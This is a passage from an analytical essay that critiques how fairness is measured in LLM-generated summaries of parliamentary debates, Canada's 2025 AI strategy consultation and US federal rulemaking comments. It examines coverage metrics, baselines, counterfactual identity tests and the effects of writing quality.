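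The recall gap doesn't show that the models react to party labels. Left-wing members may, for example, make more concrete proposals, which fit the form better. Steen and Markert showed that such differences in the source text can badly distort bias scores. On one set of news articles, a program that picked three sentences at random scored 0.15 for gender bias, while one designed to favour men in sports stories and women in family stories scored 0.02. The articles mentioned men far more often, and the second program happened to offset this.

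One study changed only the names and pronouns in an article and found little evidence that gender affected whom a summary included. The parliamentary study has no similar test, but researchers could swap the party labels on identical speeches. If the same speeches were still left out more often, their content or wording would be responsible for the gap.

### When the balance of arguments changes

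A summary can name speakers from both sides and still misreport how contested a proposal was. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested for this by having a model label each argument as supporting or attacking a numbered provision. They then calculated each provision's strength on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that support and opposition are balanced.

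One provision called for continuing a programme of better regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Claude Haiku's. Haiku's summary kept three supporting arguments and only one attack. Both summaries had a BERTScore of 0.84.

However, the strength scores probably exaggerate the distortion. Each side's combined weight approaches 1 as arguments accumulate, so the scores of long debates tend towards 0.5. With the paper's starting weight of 0.2 per argument, and no arguments about other arguments, 30 supporters against 10 attackers give a strength of 0.55, while three supporters against one attacker give 0.64. A summary that kept the proportions exactly would therefore still appear to shift towards support.

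The plain share of supporting arguments avoids this problem. Its average over the provisions in that debate was 0.50 in the source, 0.52 in Sonnet's summary and 0.65 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary still favours the proposals, but less than the strengths suggest. The labels are uncertain too, because Claude Haiku also assigned them, and it matched expert labels on 68% of test pairs.

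## Canada's AI strategy consultation: auditing official summaries

In October 2025, Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public what a new national AI strategy should contain. Over 30 days, 11,383 respondents gave more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions, and in February 2026 ISED published a report summarizing them. Unlike the European Parliament's records, which name each speaker, these responses have no labels for respondents' views, so an auditor has to find the groups in the text. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) does this for two of the consultation's eight topics and concludes that both official summaries represent respondents worse than six randomly chosen responses would.

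### How the ministry wrote its summaries

ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes a pipeline in which language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages and required at least 90% of responses to be categorized correctly. The ministry used the pipeline's output in the report, partly paraphrased and partly word for word, and calls the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". But the 90% figure measures only how well the pipeline sorted the responses. The report could still omit a theme whose responses were all sorted correctly, and the missorted responses, up to 10% of the total, could be mostly unusual opinions.

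The report also gives no figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords instead. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. A keyword count can't distinguish someone who fears ethical harms from someone who praises Canada's ethical AI companies. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, a spokesperson didn't answer the question and pointed to the published summary and data.

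In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa points out that outsiders could make such checks because the ministry had published the raw responses, and she calls for publishing them to become standard practice. Mahajan downloaded the answers on "education and skills" and on "safe AI systems and public trust". He combined each person's answers on a topic (up to three) into one text and removed texts that were very short, in French, duplicated or off-topic. This left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust, with 2,392 people in both sets. The official summary of each topic is six sentences long, or about 100 words.

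### Similarity to the nearest sentence

Mahajan's main measure turns every response and every summary sentence into an embedding. A person's coverage is the cosine similarity between their response and the closest sentence:

c_i = max_j cos(e_i, s_j)

e_i is the embedding of person i's response and s_j is the embedding of sentence j. In the high-street consultation, the comment about disabled access might have similarities of 0.35, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.62 to the officer's four sentences, so the commenter's coverage is 0.62. If the officer cuts the sentence about access, coverage drops to 0.41.

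Equal Coverage averages over all the claims in a summary, whereas here one good match is enough. This works well for a person who makes one point. But someone who makes three points gets a single embedding for all of them, which may not be close to any sentence in the summary even if the summary includes every point.

Cosine similarity also depends more on the subject of two texts than on whether they agree. "Schools should teach children to use AI" and "Schools should not teach children to use AI" would probably have very similar embeddings, so a summary sentence that contradicts a critic can still give her high coverage. Coverage can also understate how well a summary represents someone. Mahajan gives the example of a respondent who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary might fairly condense this to "concerns about job displacement", but the similarity would be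 only moderate. He therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion, although his abstract calls people with low coverage "effectively excluded".

### Six random responses as a baseline

A mean coverage of 0.51 is hard to interpret by itself, so Mahajan compared it with a baseline. He drew six responses at random, treated them as a six-sentence summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. He repeated this 2,000 times. The table gives the results with the standard deviation across the random draws.

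| Measure | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Mean coverage, random responses | 0.565 ± 0.024 | 0.579 ± 0.022 |
| Official summary relative to random | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| Wasserstein-2 distance, official summary | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| Wasserstein-2 distance, random responses | 0.671 ± 0.022 | 0.665 ± 0.024 |
| Gini coefficient of coverage | 0.183 | 0.148 |
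| People counted as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |

Both official summaries have a mean coverage about 2.1 standard deviations below the average of the random draws. If the random results follow a bell curve, roughly one draw in 55 would score that low. Mahajan reports p < 0.001, which would require no more than one of the 2,000 draws to score that low. These two rates are hard to reconcile, but a shortfall of this size on both topics is still unlikely to be luck.

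The Wasserstein-2 distance compares the responses as a whole with the summary as a whole. Texts are placed on a map where similar meanings lie close together. Each response is like an equal pile of sand, and each of the summary's six sentences is like a hole that holds one-sixth of all the sand. The distance measures how far the sand has to travel under the best plan for filling the holes. The formula averages the squared distances and then takes the square root, so long trips count for more.

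This measure builds in proportional representation because it assigns the same number of comments to each sentence. In the high-street consultation, six comments support the closure and two oppose it, so a four-sentence summary has two comments per sentence. If the officer writes three sentences for the closure and one against, every comment can be assigned to a sentence on its own side. If she writes two for and two against, two supporters' comments must be assigned to a sentence against the closure. Nearest-sentence coverage would not penalize the even split, since it lets any number of comments share a sentence.

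By this measure the evidence is weaker. The education summary is 1.6 standard deviations further from the responses than the average random draw of six responses, and the trust summary is only 0.8 further. About one random draw in five would do worse than the trust summary. This comparison is Mahajan's primary test, and it doesn't distinguish the official trust summary from a random draw.

He also compares the summaries with two stronger baselines. One picks real responses one by one to minimize the distance and reaches 0.594 on education and 0.580 on trust. The other uses the centres of the clusters described below and reaches 0.488 and 0.483. Mahajan concludes that abstractive summarization distorts opinion more than any extractive alternative would. However, many of the random draws were worse than the official trust summary, which contradicts this conclusion. The cluster centres also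 couldn't be published as a summary, because each is an average of many embeddings with no text attached. There are also nine of them on education and seven on trust, instead of six.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally coverage is spread. It is the average difference between two people's coverage, divided by twice the mean, so 0 means everyone has the same coverage. Mahajan notes that both coefficients are significantly above zero, but they would be for any summary of varied texts. The values also look wrong. The published cut-offs for exclusion imply that coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.12 on education and 0.11 on trust. With those standard deviations and the published means, the Gini coefficients could not exceed about 0.15 and 0.13. The reported figures are 0.183 and 0.148, so they must come from a different calculation.

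### Who counts as excluded

A person counts as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the mean. In any normal distribution, 15.9% of cases fall below that line. The reported rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are close to what the definition alone would produce, so they contain hardly any information about the quality of the summaries. If the ministry rewrote a summary and everyone's coverage rose by 0.2, the rate would stay the same. A summary of another consultation would probably have a similar rate.

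This also matters for the Co-creation Provenance Lab, a free tool that Mahajan built to let officials revise a summary and track how exclusion changes. If the tool recalculates the cut-off for each draft, the overall rate can stay near 16% however much the summary improves. Using the first draft's cut-off for every later draft would avoid this.

The useful evidence is which responses were excluded. Mahajan grouped the responses by their embeddings into nine clusters on education and seven on trust. GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on the ten responses closest to its centre. The table shows some of the clusters with the highest exclusion rates and, for contrast, one with no exclusions.

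| Topic | Cluster | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic Education and Community Engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through Transparency and Regulation | 251 | 50.2% |

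On education, the first three clusters contain about 94% of all excluded people. Mahajan concludes that exclusion falls mainly on dissent and scepticism. The highest exclusion rate on each topic fits that conclusion, but other results don't. One cluster of sceptical responses has an exclusion rate of 0.7%. Half the people in "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" count as excluded, although the official summary opens with the statement that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance. That cluster may contain many short or oddly worded answers, or its name may be misleading, but either way, distance from the summary doesn't necessarily mean disagreement with it.

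Any six-sentence summary will also be far from some clusters. The education cluster with the highest exclusion rate has 7% of the respondents, so proportional representation would give it less than half a sentence. Nearly two-thirds of random draws of six responses would include nobody from it. Calculating each cluster's exclusion rate for the random draws would show how much of the concentration comes from brevity alone.

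A stronger argument against the education summary does not depend on a cut-off. Three of the nine education clusters have names that refer to scepticism, opposition or critique. Together they contain 864 respondents, or 35% of the total, which is proportionally enough for two of the summary's six sentences. The official summary begins by stating that respondents "had a clear view" in favour of digital literacy for everyone and advanced AI skills for specialists. It does not report that anyone opposed AI in schools. Its last sentence lists job losses, environmental harm and cognitive dependency as concerns, then presents them as reasons for "human-centred education". This argument still relies on the cluster names, which a person should check against a sample of responses.

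The trust summary does better, reporting in its last sentence that many respondents "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demanded strict regulation. A later passage in the ministry's report, covering all the topics, also acknowledges that opinion was divided between optimism and scepticism. Someone who read only about education would miss this division.

### The advantage of sounding like a respondent

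Random responses have two advantages over official sentences as a baseline, neither related to fairness. The first is that people answering the same questions in their own words tend to write in a similar style, whereas a ministry writes sentences that begin with "Respondents called for". Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so six quotations may score higher than six official sentences with the same content.

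The second is length. Each random response can contain answers to all three questions on the topic, while an official sentence usually covers one or two points and may depend on the sentence before it. The education summary includes the sentence "Public infrastructure must ensure equitable access to these opportunities." When it is embedded alone, nothing in it shows that the opportunities are courses and training. Its average similarity to the ten closest responses is 0.491, the lowest of all twelve sentences, and Mahajan describes it as an editorial addition with no close counterpart among the responses. But one of the three education questions asked how Canada could ensure equitable access to AI literacy, so it would be very surprising if nobody had written about equitable access.

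In his methods section, Mahajan describes controlling for style by having a language model rewrite the official summary neutrally, then measuring it again. However, his results section compares the summaries only with the random, greedy and cluster-centre baselines. The rewritten version would be the most informative of the four comparisons, because a shortfall that disappeared after rewriting would be due to style.

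To address doubts about the measure, he repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, whose coverage scores had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.86 with the original ones. The models agreed on whether a person was excluded in 86% to 91% of cases. Because each model excludes about 16% of people, this means that only roughly 55% to 75% of those excluded by one model are also excluded by the other. The findings about clusters are more stable, since all three models place the same clusters at a disadvantage. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 2 standard deviations below the mean lowers the education exclusion rate from 31.8% to 1.6%, but the clusters stay in the same order.

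These checks answer the objection about the cut-off well, since the pattern across clusters doesn't depend on it. The objection about style remains, because all three embedding models may respond to style in the same way. Official prose could even explain part of the difference between clusters, since people who write about workforce skills may share more of a ministry's vocabulary than people who distrust the ministry do.

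### Brevity, distinctiveness and register

Mahajan also estimated how the way people write affects their coverage, using four features of their responses. The first two describe register and are based on word counts. A response counts as assertive if its share of words such as "must", "requires", "essential" and "absolutely" is above the median, and as hedged if the same is true of expressions such as "perhaps", "might" and "I think", so one response can be both. The third feature is being among the shortest fifth of responses. The fourth, which he calls semantic isolation, is being among the two-fifths furthest from the centre of a cluster.

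| Feature | Effect on coverage, education | Effect on coverage, trust |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Isolated | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| Assertive | +0.023 | +0.025 |
| Hedged | +0.003 | +0.014 |

These effects are modest. Brevity lowers coverage by about a third of a standard deviation. The education cluster with the highest exclusion rate averages 0.325 coverage, which is 0.189 below the overall mean, a gap about five times the effect of brevity. In Mahajan's estimates, assertive language raises coverage more than hedging does on both topics, which contradicts the warning in his discussion that people who use direct instead of hedged language get lower coverage.

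The estimates come from a method called augmented inverse propensity weighting:

effect = (1/n) Σ_i [ m₁(X_i) − m₀(X_i) + T_i · (Y_i − m₁(X_i)) / p(X_i) − (1 − T_i) · (Y_i − m₀(X_i)) / (1 − p(X_i)) ]

Y_i is a person's coverage, and T_i is 1 if the response has the feature, such as being short, and 0 if not. X_i stands for the other characteristics that the method holds constant. One model predicts coverage with the feature (m₁) and without it (m₀), and another predicts the probability of having the feature (p). The first two terms give the predicted difference for each person. The other two correct this difference using the errors in predicted coverage, with more weight on people whose T_i was unlikely given their X_i. If either model is right, the estimate approaches the true effect as the sample grows.

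For this to be a causal effect, X_i has to include everything that influences both the feature and coverage. Mahajan acknowledges that education, policy expertise and command of English are missing, and therefore calls the effects structural rather than strictly causal. The characteristics he lists also omit the topic of each response, which may matter more. His published list of assertive words includes "critical", so a response that recommends teaching "critical thinking" would count as more assertive. A sentence in the education summary begins with "critical thinking", so such a response would match the summary because of its subject, but the method would attribute the match to its tone.

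The method also requires that people with the same characteristics could be in either group. That fails here because X_i includes the measurements that define the features. For example, responses of exactly 20 words either all count as short or all don't, so the method can't compare short responses with others of the same length. The model has to extrapolate, which can distort the estimates. In an ordinary regression, coverage on education falls by 0.083 for each standard deviation of isolation, which would put the isolated group about 0.13 below the others if isolation had a bell-shaped distribution. The weighting method gives 0.010, presumably because it has already held isolation constant before estimating its effect.

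The regression's larger figure isn't clear evidence of unfairness either. A text far from the centre of every cluster is unlike most other texts, so it is likely to be unlike a summary too. The same problem affected the minority opinions that DeliberationBank identified by their embeddings. Mahajan's results are also inconsistent when features are combined. The penalty for being both short and isolated is smaller than the sum of the two separate penalties on the topic of education, but larger than the sum on trust.

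Coverage on one topic predicts coverage on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.62 among the 2,392 people who answered both. Of these people, 154 count as excluded on both topics, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan attributes this partly to writing style. But people also carry their opinions from one topic to the next, and someone who rejects AI in schools probably rejects it elsewhere. To separate style from opinion, researchers need experiments that change only the wording of an argument, as one study of comments on US regulations does. Mahajan's word lists also don't measure dialect, spelling or grammar, so his results for register don't directly apply to people who write with errors.

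### Concepts kept and lost

The last measure compares key phrases. A program extracted about 2,270 different phrases from the responses on each topic and 30 from each summary. Precision is the share of the summary's phrases that occur among the respondents' phrases, and recall is the share of the respondents' phrases that occur in the summary. Precision was 76.7% on education and 83.3% on trust, while recall was 13.2% on education and 18.2% on trust.

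Even a fair summary should have high precision and low recall when it condenses thousands of responses into 100 words. Mahajan is therefore wrong to call this asymmetry "inconsistent with good-faith compression" and to argue that a fair summary would have roughly equal precision and recall. If the ministry had copied 30 phrases from the responses word for word and each phrase matched only itself, precision would be 100% and recall would be 1.3%. The reported recall is higher because the matching uses word stems, so a word like "literacy" in the summary can match many different phrases. Recall also gives a phrase used by one person the same weight as a phrase used by a thousand.

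In a more useful comparison of matched phrases, GPT-4o-mini labelled 5 of 20 concepts as softened in the education summary and 4 of 20 in the trust summary, mostly concepts that expressed urgency, opposition or risk. The sample is small, and Mahajan tested the labels only by running the same model five times. The labels were consistent across runs, but this doesn't show that people would agree with them.

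### Whether the language models were responsible

Mahajan attributes the shortfall to "a structural property of neural summarization". The audit can't establish this, because it measures a text that several language models, human reviewers and the ministry's drafters helped to produce. The audit also has no human-written summary of the same responses for comparison, and in PerspectiveSumm the human summaries often scored as less fair than the model's. Scassa similarly points out that people also put a favourable spin on consultations without AI.

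A related case suggests that the instructions and the drafting matter. The ministry used the same approach to summarize 32 reports by its expert task force. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, gave those reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and the areas of disagreement. He found that the experts disagreed over how quickly and how broadly to regulate AI, but the official summary largely omits this disagreement. Language models can evidently report disagreement when asked to. Running the ministry's models on the public responses with and without such a request, and scoring the unedited output, would help show whether the dissent was lost in the pipeline or in the drafting.

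Neither that test nor Mahajan's audit could detect the views of people who never replied. A group of civil society organizations and individuals boycotted the consultation because of its short deadline, a survey they considered biased and the task force's membership. Their absence doesn't lower anyone's coverage, because every measure in the audit is based on the responses the ministry received, as if they were the full range of opinion.

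## US rulemaking comments: changing the commenter's identity and spelling while keeping the argument

In Canada's consultation, assertive responses had slightly higher coverage, but only an experiment could show whether their style was the reason. Researchers run such an experiment by taking one comment, changing a single feature, such as the writer's name or spelling, and having a model summarize both versions. Because the argument stays the same, any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the change. Researchers call this a counterfactual design because it tests what the summary would have been if someone else had sent the same comment.

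The council officer could do this with the comment about disabled access, introducing its writer as a financial analyst in one version and a street vendor in the other. A fair model should treat the two versions alike, so she wouldn't have to decide how much space each group is due. But she would need many comments, because a model often words a summary differently when it summarizes the same text again.

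The design suits US rulemaking because federal agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored significant ones. According to *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 42.3 million comments, when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time. Several agencies already use AI to sort or analyse comments, typically through cloud services that the federal programme FedRAMP has certified for security but not for fairness.

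In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models available through such services. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

### 182 comments and 32 identities

The researchers downloaded 9,438 comments on two proposals, one concerning the Department of the Interior's rules for environmental reviews and the other a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to repeal greenhouse gas standards for power plants. Nearly three-quarters of the comments were near-duplicates of others. After further exclusions, including comments under 50 words or not in English, 182 remained, of which 143 opposed the proposal they addressed.

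The researchers removed all signs of the writer's identity from each comment and added a new identity. Each version opens with "My name is", followed by a name and an occupation, and ends with the name again. There are sixteen names, two for each combination of gender and four racial groups, such as Mary Miller, Darnell Washington, Luz Garcia and Hung Nguyen. Each name appears once as a financial analyst and once as a street vendor, which makes 32 identities. The analyst scores 67 on a scale of occupational prestige and the vendor 22. Neither job has an obvious connection with environmental rules. If one version had come from a power-plant engineer, treating it differently could have been justified.

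The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.3. Each model received one comment at a time with a short request to summarize it. Kim and colleagues left out reasoning models such as GPT-5, which don't allow the setting that makes output least random.

The paper describes 65 versions of each comment: one without an identity, 32 with identities, and 32 with identities and added errors. With 182 comments and eight models, that would give 94,640 summaries, but the paper reports over 106,000. The figures differ because only 94 comments have versions with errors, and the researchers also repeated some summaries and tried other prompts. The following reconstruction matches the number of calls they report for each model.

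| Purpose | Calculation | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with a name and job | 182 × 32 | 5,824 |
| Comments without an identity | 182 × 1 | 182 |
| Comments with added errors | 94 × 32 | 3,008 |
| Four extra runs on 20 comments | 20 × 33 × 4 | 2,640 |
| Two other prompts on 25 comments | 25 × 33 × 2 | 1,650 |
| Total | | 13,304 |

Eight models made 106,432 calls, of which 98 failed, all of them to GPT-4.

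### Four measures of a changed summary

Kim and colleagues scored each summary in four ways:

- **Semantic similarity** is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the summary and the original comment. The researchers treat it as the most important measure, since a low score suggests that the summary lost some of the meaning.
- **Tone** is a sentiment classifier's score, from −1 for negative to 1 for positive.
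- **Compression** is the number of words in the summary divided by the number in the comment.
- **Readability** is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs. The formula is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

For each measure m, they calculated how much adding an identity changed the score:

Δ = m(summary with identity) − m(summary without identity)

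The summary without an identity cancels out in a comparison of the two jobs, so the occupation effect is the vendor's average score minus the analyst's.

As in Mahajan's audit, a summary that reversed the commenter's position could still have a high similarity score.

### Financial analyst or street vendor

Occupation was the only part of the identity that had a consistent effect.

| Measure | Vendor minus analyst | Average score of all summaries | Effect with the two other prompts |
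|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | −0.010 | 0.77 | Both |
| Tone | +0.028 | −0.25 | One |
| Compression | −0.003 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Grade level | −0.71 | 18.3 | Both |

These differences are small. For a 300-word comment, the vendor's summary was about one word shorter than the analyst's. Most tone scores were close to −1 or 1, so a shift of 0.028 is equivalent to about one summary in 70 changing from negative to positive. But similarity was lower for the vendor with all eight models and for both agencies' comments, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

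It is less clear that the summaries lost any of the vendor's argument. Kim and colleagues quote two summaries of attributed comments. Both mention the writer's job, and the job title itself affects the scores. Replacing "financial analyst" (six syllables) with "street vendor" (three) lowers the grade level of a 50-word summary by 11.8 × 3 / 50 = 0.71, as much as the whole reported effect. In a 200-word summary, the change would account for a quarter of the effect.

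The job title could also lower similarity. The original comment mentions neither job, and "street vendor" is probably further from the language of regulation than "financial analyst". Adding any name and job lowered similarity by about 0.037 on average, over three times the gap between the two jobs. Deleting names and jobs from the summaries before scoring them would show how much of the gap remains.

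The same explanation may apply to an exploratory finding that the gap was wider for poorly written comments. If those comments were also shorter, their summaries probably were too, so a job title would make up a larger share of each summary.

The paper's most striking example is weak evidence. Without an identity, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized one EPA submission in detail. When the same text was attributed to "Mary Miller, a street vendor", the model wrote that she had given her name and job and offered no further substantive feedback. Kim and colleagues present this as a dismissal of her argument. But the submission was a page from the Federal Register, the government's official journal, about an EPA assessment of a chemical, so there was reason to conclude that Miller hadn't written it. The example also compares the vendor only with a version that had no identity, so it doesn't show how the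 model would have treated an analyst who sent in the same page.

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the occupation effect. Models may have learned to associate professional status with credibility, or their training data may contain more financial analysts than street vendors writing about regulation. *DOCKET* gives some indirect support for the idea that models associate rulemaking with institutions. When asked in that study how a rule should change, models mostly repeated claims from government and industry commenters, and rarely those from unions, advocates or individuals. Telling the models to adopt a persona didn't change this. But the experiment tested how models write comments, and they may summarize other people's comments differently.

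Under either explanation, two jobs are too few to support a conclusion about social status. The vendor effect could be specific to the words "street vendor", just as an effect of one name could be specific to that name. Kim and colleagues argue that the effect is robust because it changed by 0% when they adjusted for individual names. But every name appears equally often with each job, so that adjustment can hardly change the difference between the jobs. A test with twenty jobs at different levels of prestige would be more informative.

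### Race and gender

The researchers found small race effects on tone and compression, but not on similarity or readability, and these effects disappeared with the other prompts. The effects also varied by name. On an index combining all four measures, three of the Asian names changed summaries more than average, while Hung Nguyen was close to average. Kim and colleagues conclude that models react to particular names rather than to race, and that gender has no effect.

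The evidence for no effect is weaker than they suggest. The table shows differences in similarity, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates.

| Comparison | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor minus analyst | −0.010 | −0.011 to −0.009 |
| Asian minus White names | −0.015 | −0.031 to 0.000 |
| Black minus White names | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.008 |
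| Hispanic minus White names | −0.004 | −0.019 to 0.012 |
| Women minus men | −0.006 | −0.017 to 0.004 |

The estimated gap between Asian and White names is larger than the gap between the two jobs, but it isn't statistically significant because there are only four names in each group and results vary a lot between them. The estimated gender gap is more than half the size of the job gap, and its interval includes a gap as large as the one between jobs. The interval for jobs is much narrower because the same sixteen names appear with both jobs and the calculation doesn't allow for variation between jobs. If the researchers had used only one Asian and one White name, the interval for race would have been narrow too.

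In the published analysis, Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, strongly favour no effect of race or gender. But the calculation uses the number of summaries, about 46,500, as its sample size, which exaggerates the evidence because only sixteen names vary.

The claim that gender had no effect in any analysis also conflicts with the paper's appendix. In exploratory tests, the gender gap in similarity varied with the comment's length and writing quality, and one of the other prompts produced a gender difference in readability. The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so these results leave open whether there is a gender bias.

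A pilot study had used about 25 names for each combination of race and gender, but only four comments. Its summaries also changed most for Asian names, and the direction of the race effects varied by model. A study with many names and many comments could settle whether there is a race effect.

### Differences between providers

The similarity gap between occupations was widest for Anthropic's Claude models, at about 0.013, and narrowest for Google's Gemini models, at about 0.009. Kim and colleagues point out that an agency's choice of provider therefore affects the size of the gap, and they suggest adding fairness tests to federal procurement.

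The gap alone would be a poor basis for that choice. Adding an identity raised the Claude models' average similarity by only 0.004 but lowered the Gemini models' by 0.057. By these figures, similarity fell by about 0.053 for a financial analyst with Gemini and by about 0.003 for a street vendor with Claude, each compared with the same model's summary of the anonymous comment. Gemini's scores differed less between the two jobs, but its summaries of both moved further from the original comment than Claude's did. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had the least repeatable similarity scores of the eight models.

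An agency could avoid much of the problem by removing names and job titles before the model reads the comments. This would sometimes remove relevant information, such as the job of a delivery driver who writes to the council about deliveries.

### What writing quality includes

The researchers also examined whether better-written comments get more faithful summaries. Two language models rated each comment from 1 to 5 on five aspects of writing, and two people resolved large disagreements. Each extra point on the average rating was associated with a 0.094 increase in similarity, about nine times the occupation effect.

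The table shows how much of the variation between comments each aspect accounts for on its own, as calculated from the published test statistics.

| Aspect | What the raters judged | Similarity | Compression | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Clear position, developed arguments | 61% | 40% | 16% |
| Organization | Logical structure, transitions | 63% | 39% | 15% |
| Language use | Correct grammar, varied sentences | 46% | 27% | 6% |
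| Vocabulary | Range, precision, suitable register | 52% | 47% | 16% |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation, capital letters | 17% | 1% | 1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the substance of an argument matters and surface errors don't. But they count language use and vocabulary as substance, even though these include grammar and register, which are hard for people writing in a second language. Spelling and punctuation also predicted similarity, though less strongly than the other aspects. The five ratings probably overlap a lot, since people who organize an argument well often spell well too, so the table isn't enough to tell which aspect is responsible.

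Similarity may also be higher for well-written comments because they read more like a model's prose. These results compare different comments, so they have the same problem as the Canadian estimates.

### Adding errors to the same comment

The error test avoids this problem by comparing each comment with a misspelled copy of itself. The researchers took the 94 comments with below-average writing ratings and used a program to insert six kinds of error:

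- misspellings, such as "enviroment" and "recieve"
- missing or unnecessary capital letters
- missing or unnecessary articles
- wrong prepositions
- singular nouns in place of plurals, or the reverse
- wrong verb forms, as in "he go yesterday"

They then compared summaries of the versions with and without errors, using all 32 identities and eight models. The differences were tiny, at most 0.014 standard deviations on any of the four measures. Only the difference in compression was statistically significant. The effect of the errors did not differ detectably by race, gender or occupation.

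This is good evidence that the models can handle a few spelling errors. The program varied the errors across 94 comments, whereas the test of names depended on a handful of examples. Kim and colleagues reasonably advise agencies not to bother correcting spelling before summarization. They also expect similar results for comments by non-native speakers, but the test doesn't support that.

The researchers added only about 2 to 2.5 errors per 100 words, while the paper cites averages of about 4 for native speakers and 7 for people writing in a second language. They checked by hand that the altered comments sounded natural and were easy to understand, so they didn't test errors that make a sentence ambiguous. The comments came from the lower-rated half of the sample and many probably contained errors already, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of the first few errors in a clean text.

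The errors were also isolated slips in otherwise unchanged sentences. No comment was rewritten in a dialect such as African-American English, which has its own consistent grammar, or with the phrasing and sentence structure of a second-language writer. A harder test would have speakers of such dialects and second-language writers restate the same argument in their own words, and have other readers confirm that the content hadn't changed.

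The models also summarized each comment separately, so they had to write about even a badly written one. When the council's model condenses eight comments into four sentences, it can leave out the one that is hardest to read. A metric based on group shares would show this only if the evaluator had grouped the comments by writing quality. An evaluator could adapt the experiment by putting the same comment, with and without errors, among seven others and checking how often its argument appears in the joint summary.

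### The Democratic Representation Index

*When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, reports much larger effects from a similar design. The plan was to summarize 10,000 federal comments without demographic details and then with different ages, genders, education levels, political affiliations and locations. The Democratic Representation Index scores the differences between summaries from 0 to 1, where 1 means demographic details make no difference. In initial testing, models certified under FedRAMP averaged below 0.5.

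The abstract lists three methods for measuring bias. The first uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a summary's meaning shifts. The second uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The third analyzes framing. The abstract doesn't explain how these produce a single number, or how many comments the initial testing covered. According to the abstract, a score below 0.5 means citizens are represented at "less than half of parity", but without a formula, readers can't tell whether half the score means half the representation. The index therefore can't be compared with the one-point difference in similarity that Kim and colleagues found.

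A distance between two summaries also includes harmless changes. In the pilot study by Kim and colleagues, even the most consistent model gave identical text across five runs in only 44% of cases, with the randomness setting at zero. If the index includes every change in wording or meaning, it could fall well below 1 for a model that ignores demographics. Summarizing the same version twice would show how much of the shift is ordinary variation.

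The examples in the abstract have a similar problem. One is that phrases such as "She urges" appeared only for women. The pronoun for a female commenter is normally "she", so the useful comparison is with how often the model writes "he urges" for men. Another is that "incoherence" in one summary became "strategic flaw" in another, which might equally happen between two runs on the same text.

According to the abstract, the bias arises because models infer people's education from their writing style and favour professional language. This would matter to anyone who writes informally, but the experiment it describes changes the demographic details and not the writing. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change the style and keep the demographic details fixed.

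## Whether the metrics detect bias against informal or non-fluent writing

A summarizer might leave out comments because they contain slang, dialect or a learner's grammar. A fairness metric can detect this only if the evaluator groups the comments by register and the scorer is as accurate on informal text as on standard English. Without those conditions, Equal Coverage, which compares each group's coverage with the overall coverage, can give a perfect score to a summary that omits every informal comment or a poor score to one that omits nothing.

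### A miss and a false alarm

Suppose half the supporters and half the opponents in the high-street consultation write fluently, and the rest write informally. The three fluent supporters say the street would be safer, and the three informal ones complain about exhaust fumes. The fluent opponent writes about deliveries, and the informal one writes about disabled access. The summary claims that the street would be safer and that deliveries would be harder.

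| Writers | Comments that entail the safety claim | Comments that entail the deliveries claim | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fluent supporters | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 informal supporters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 fluent opponent | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 informal opponent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

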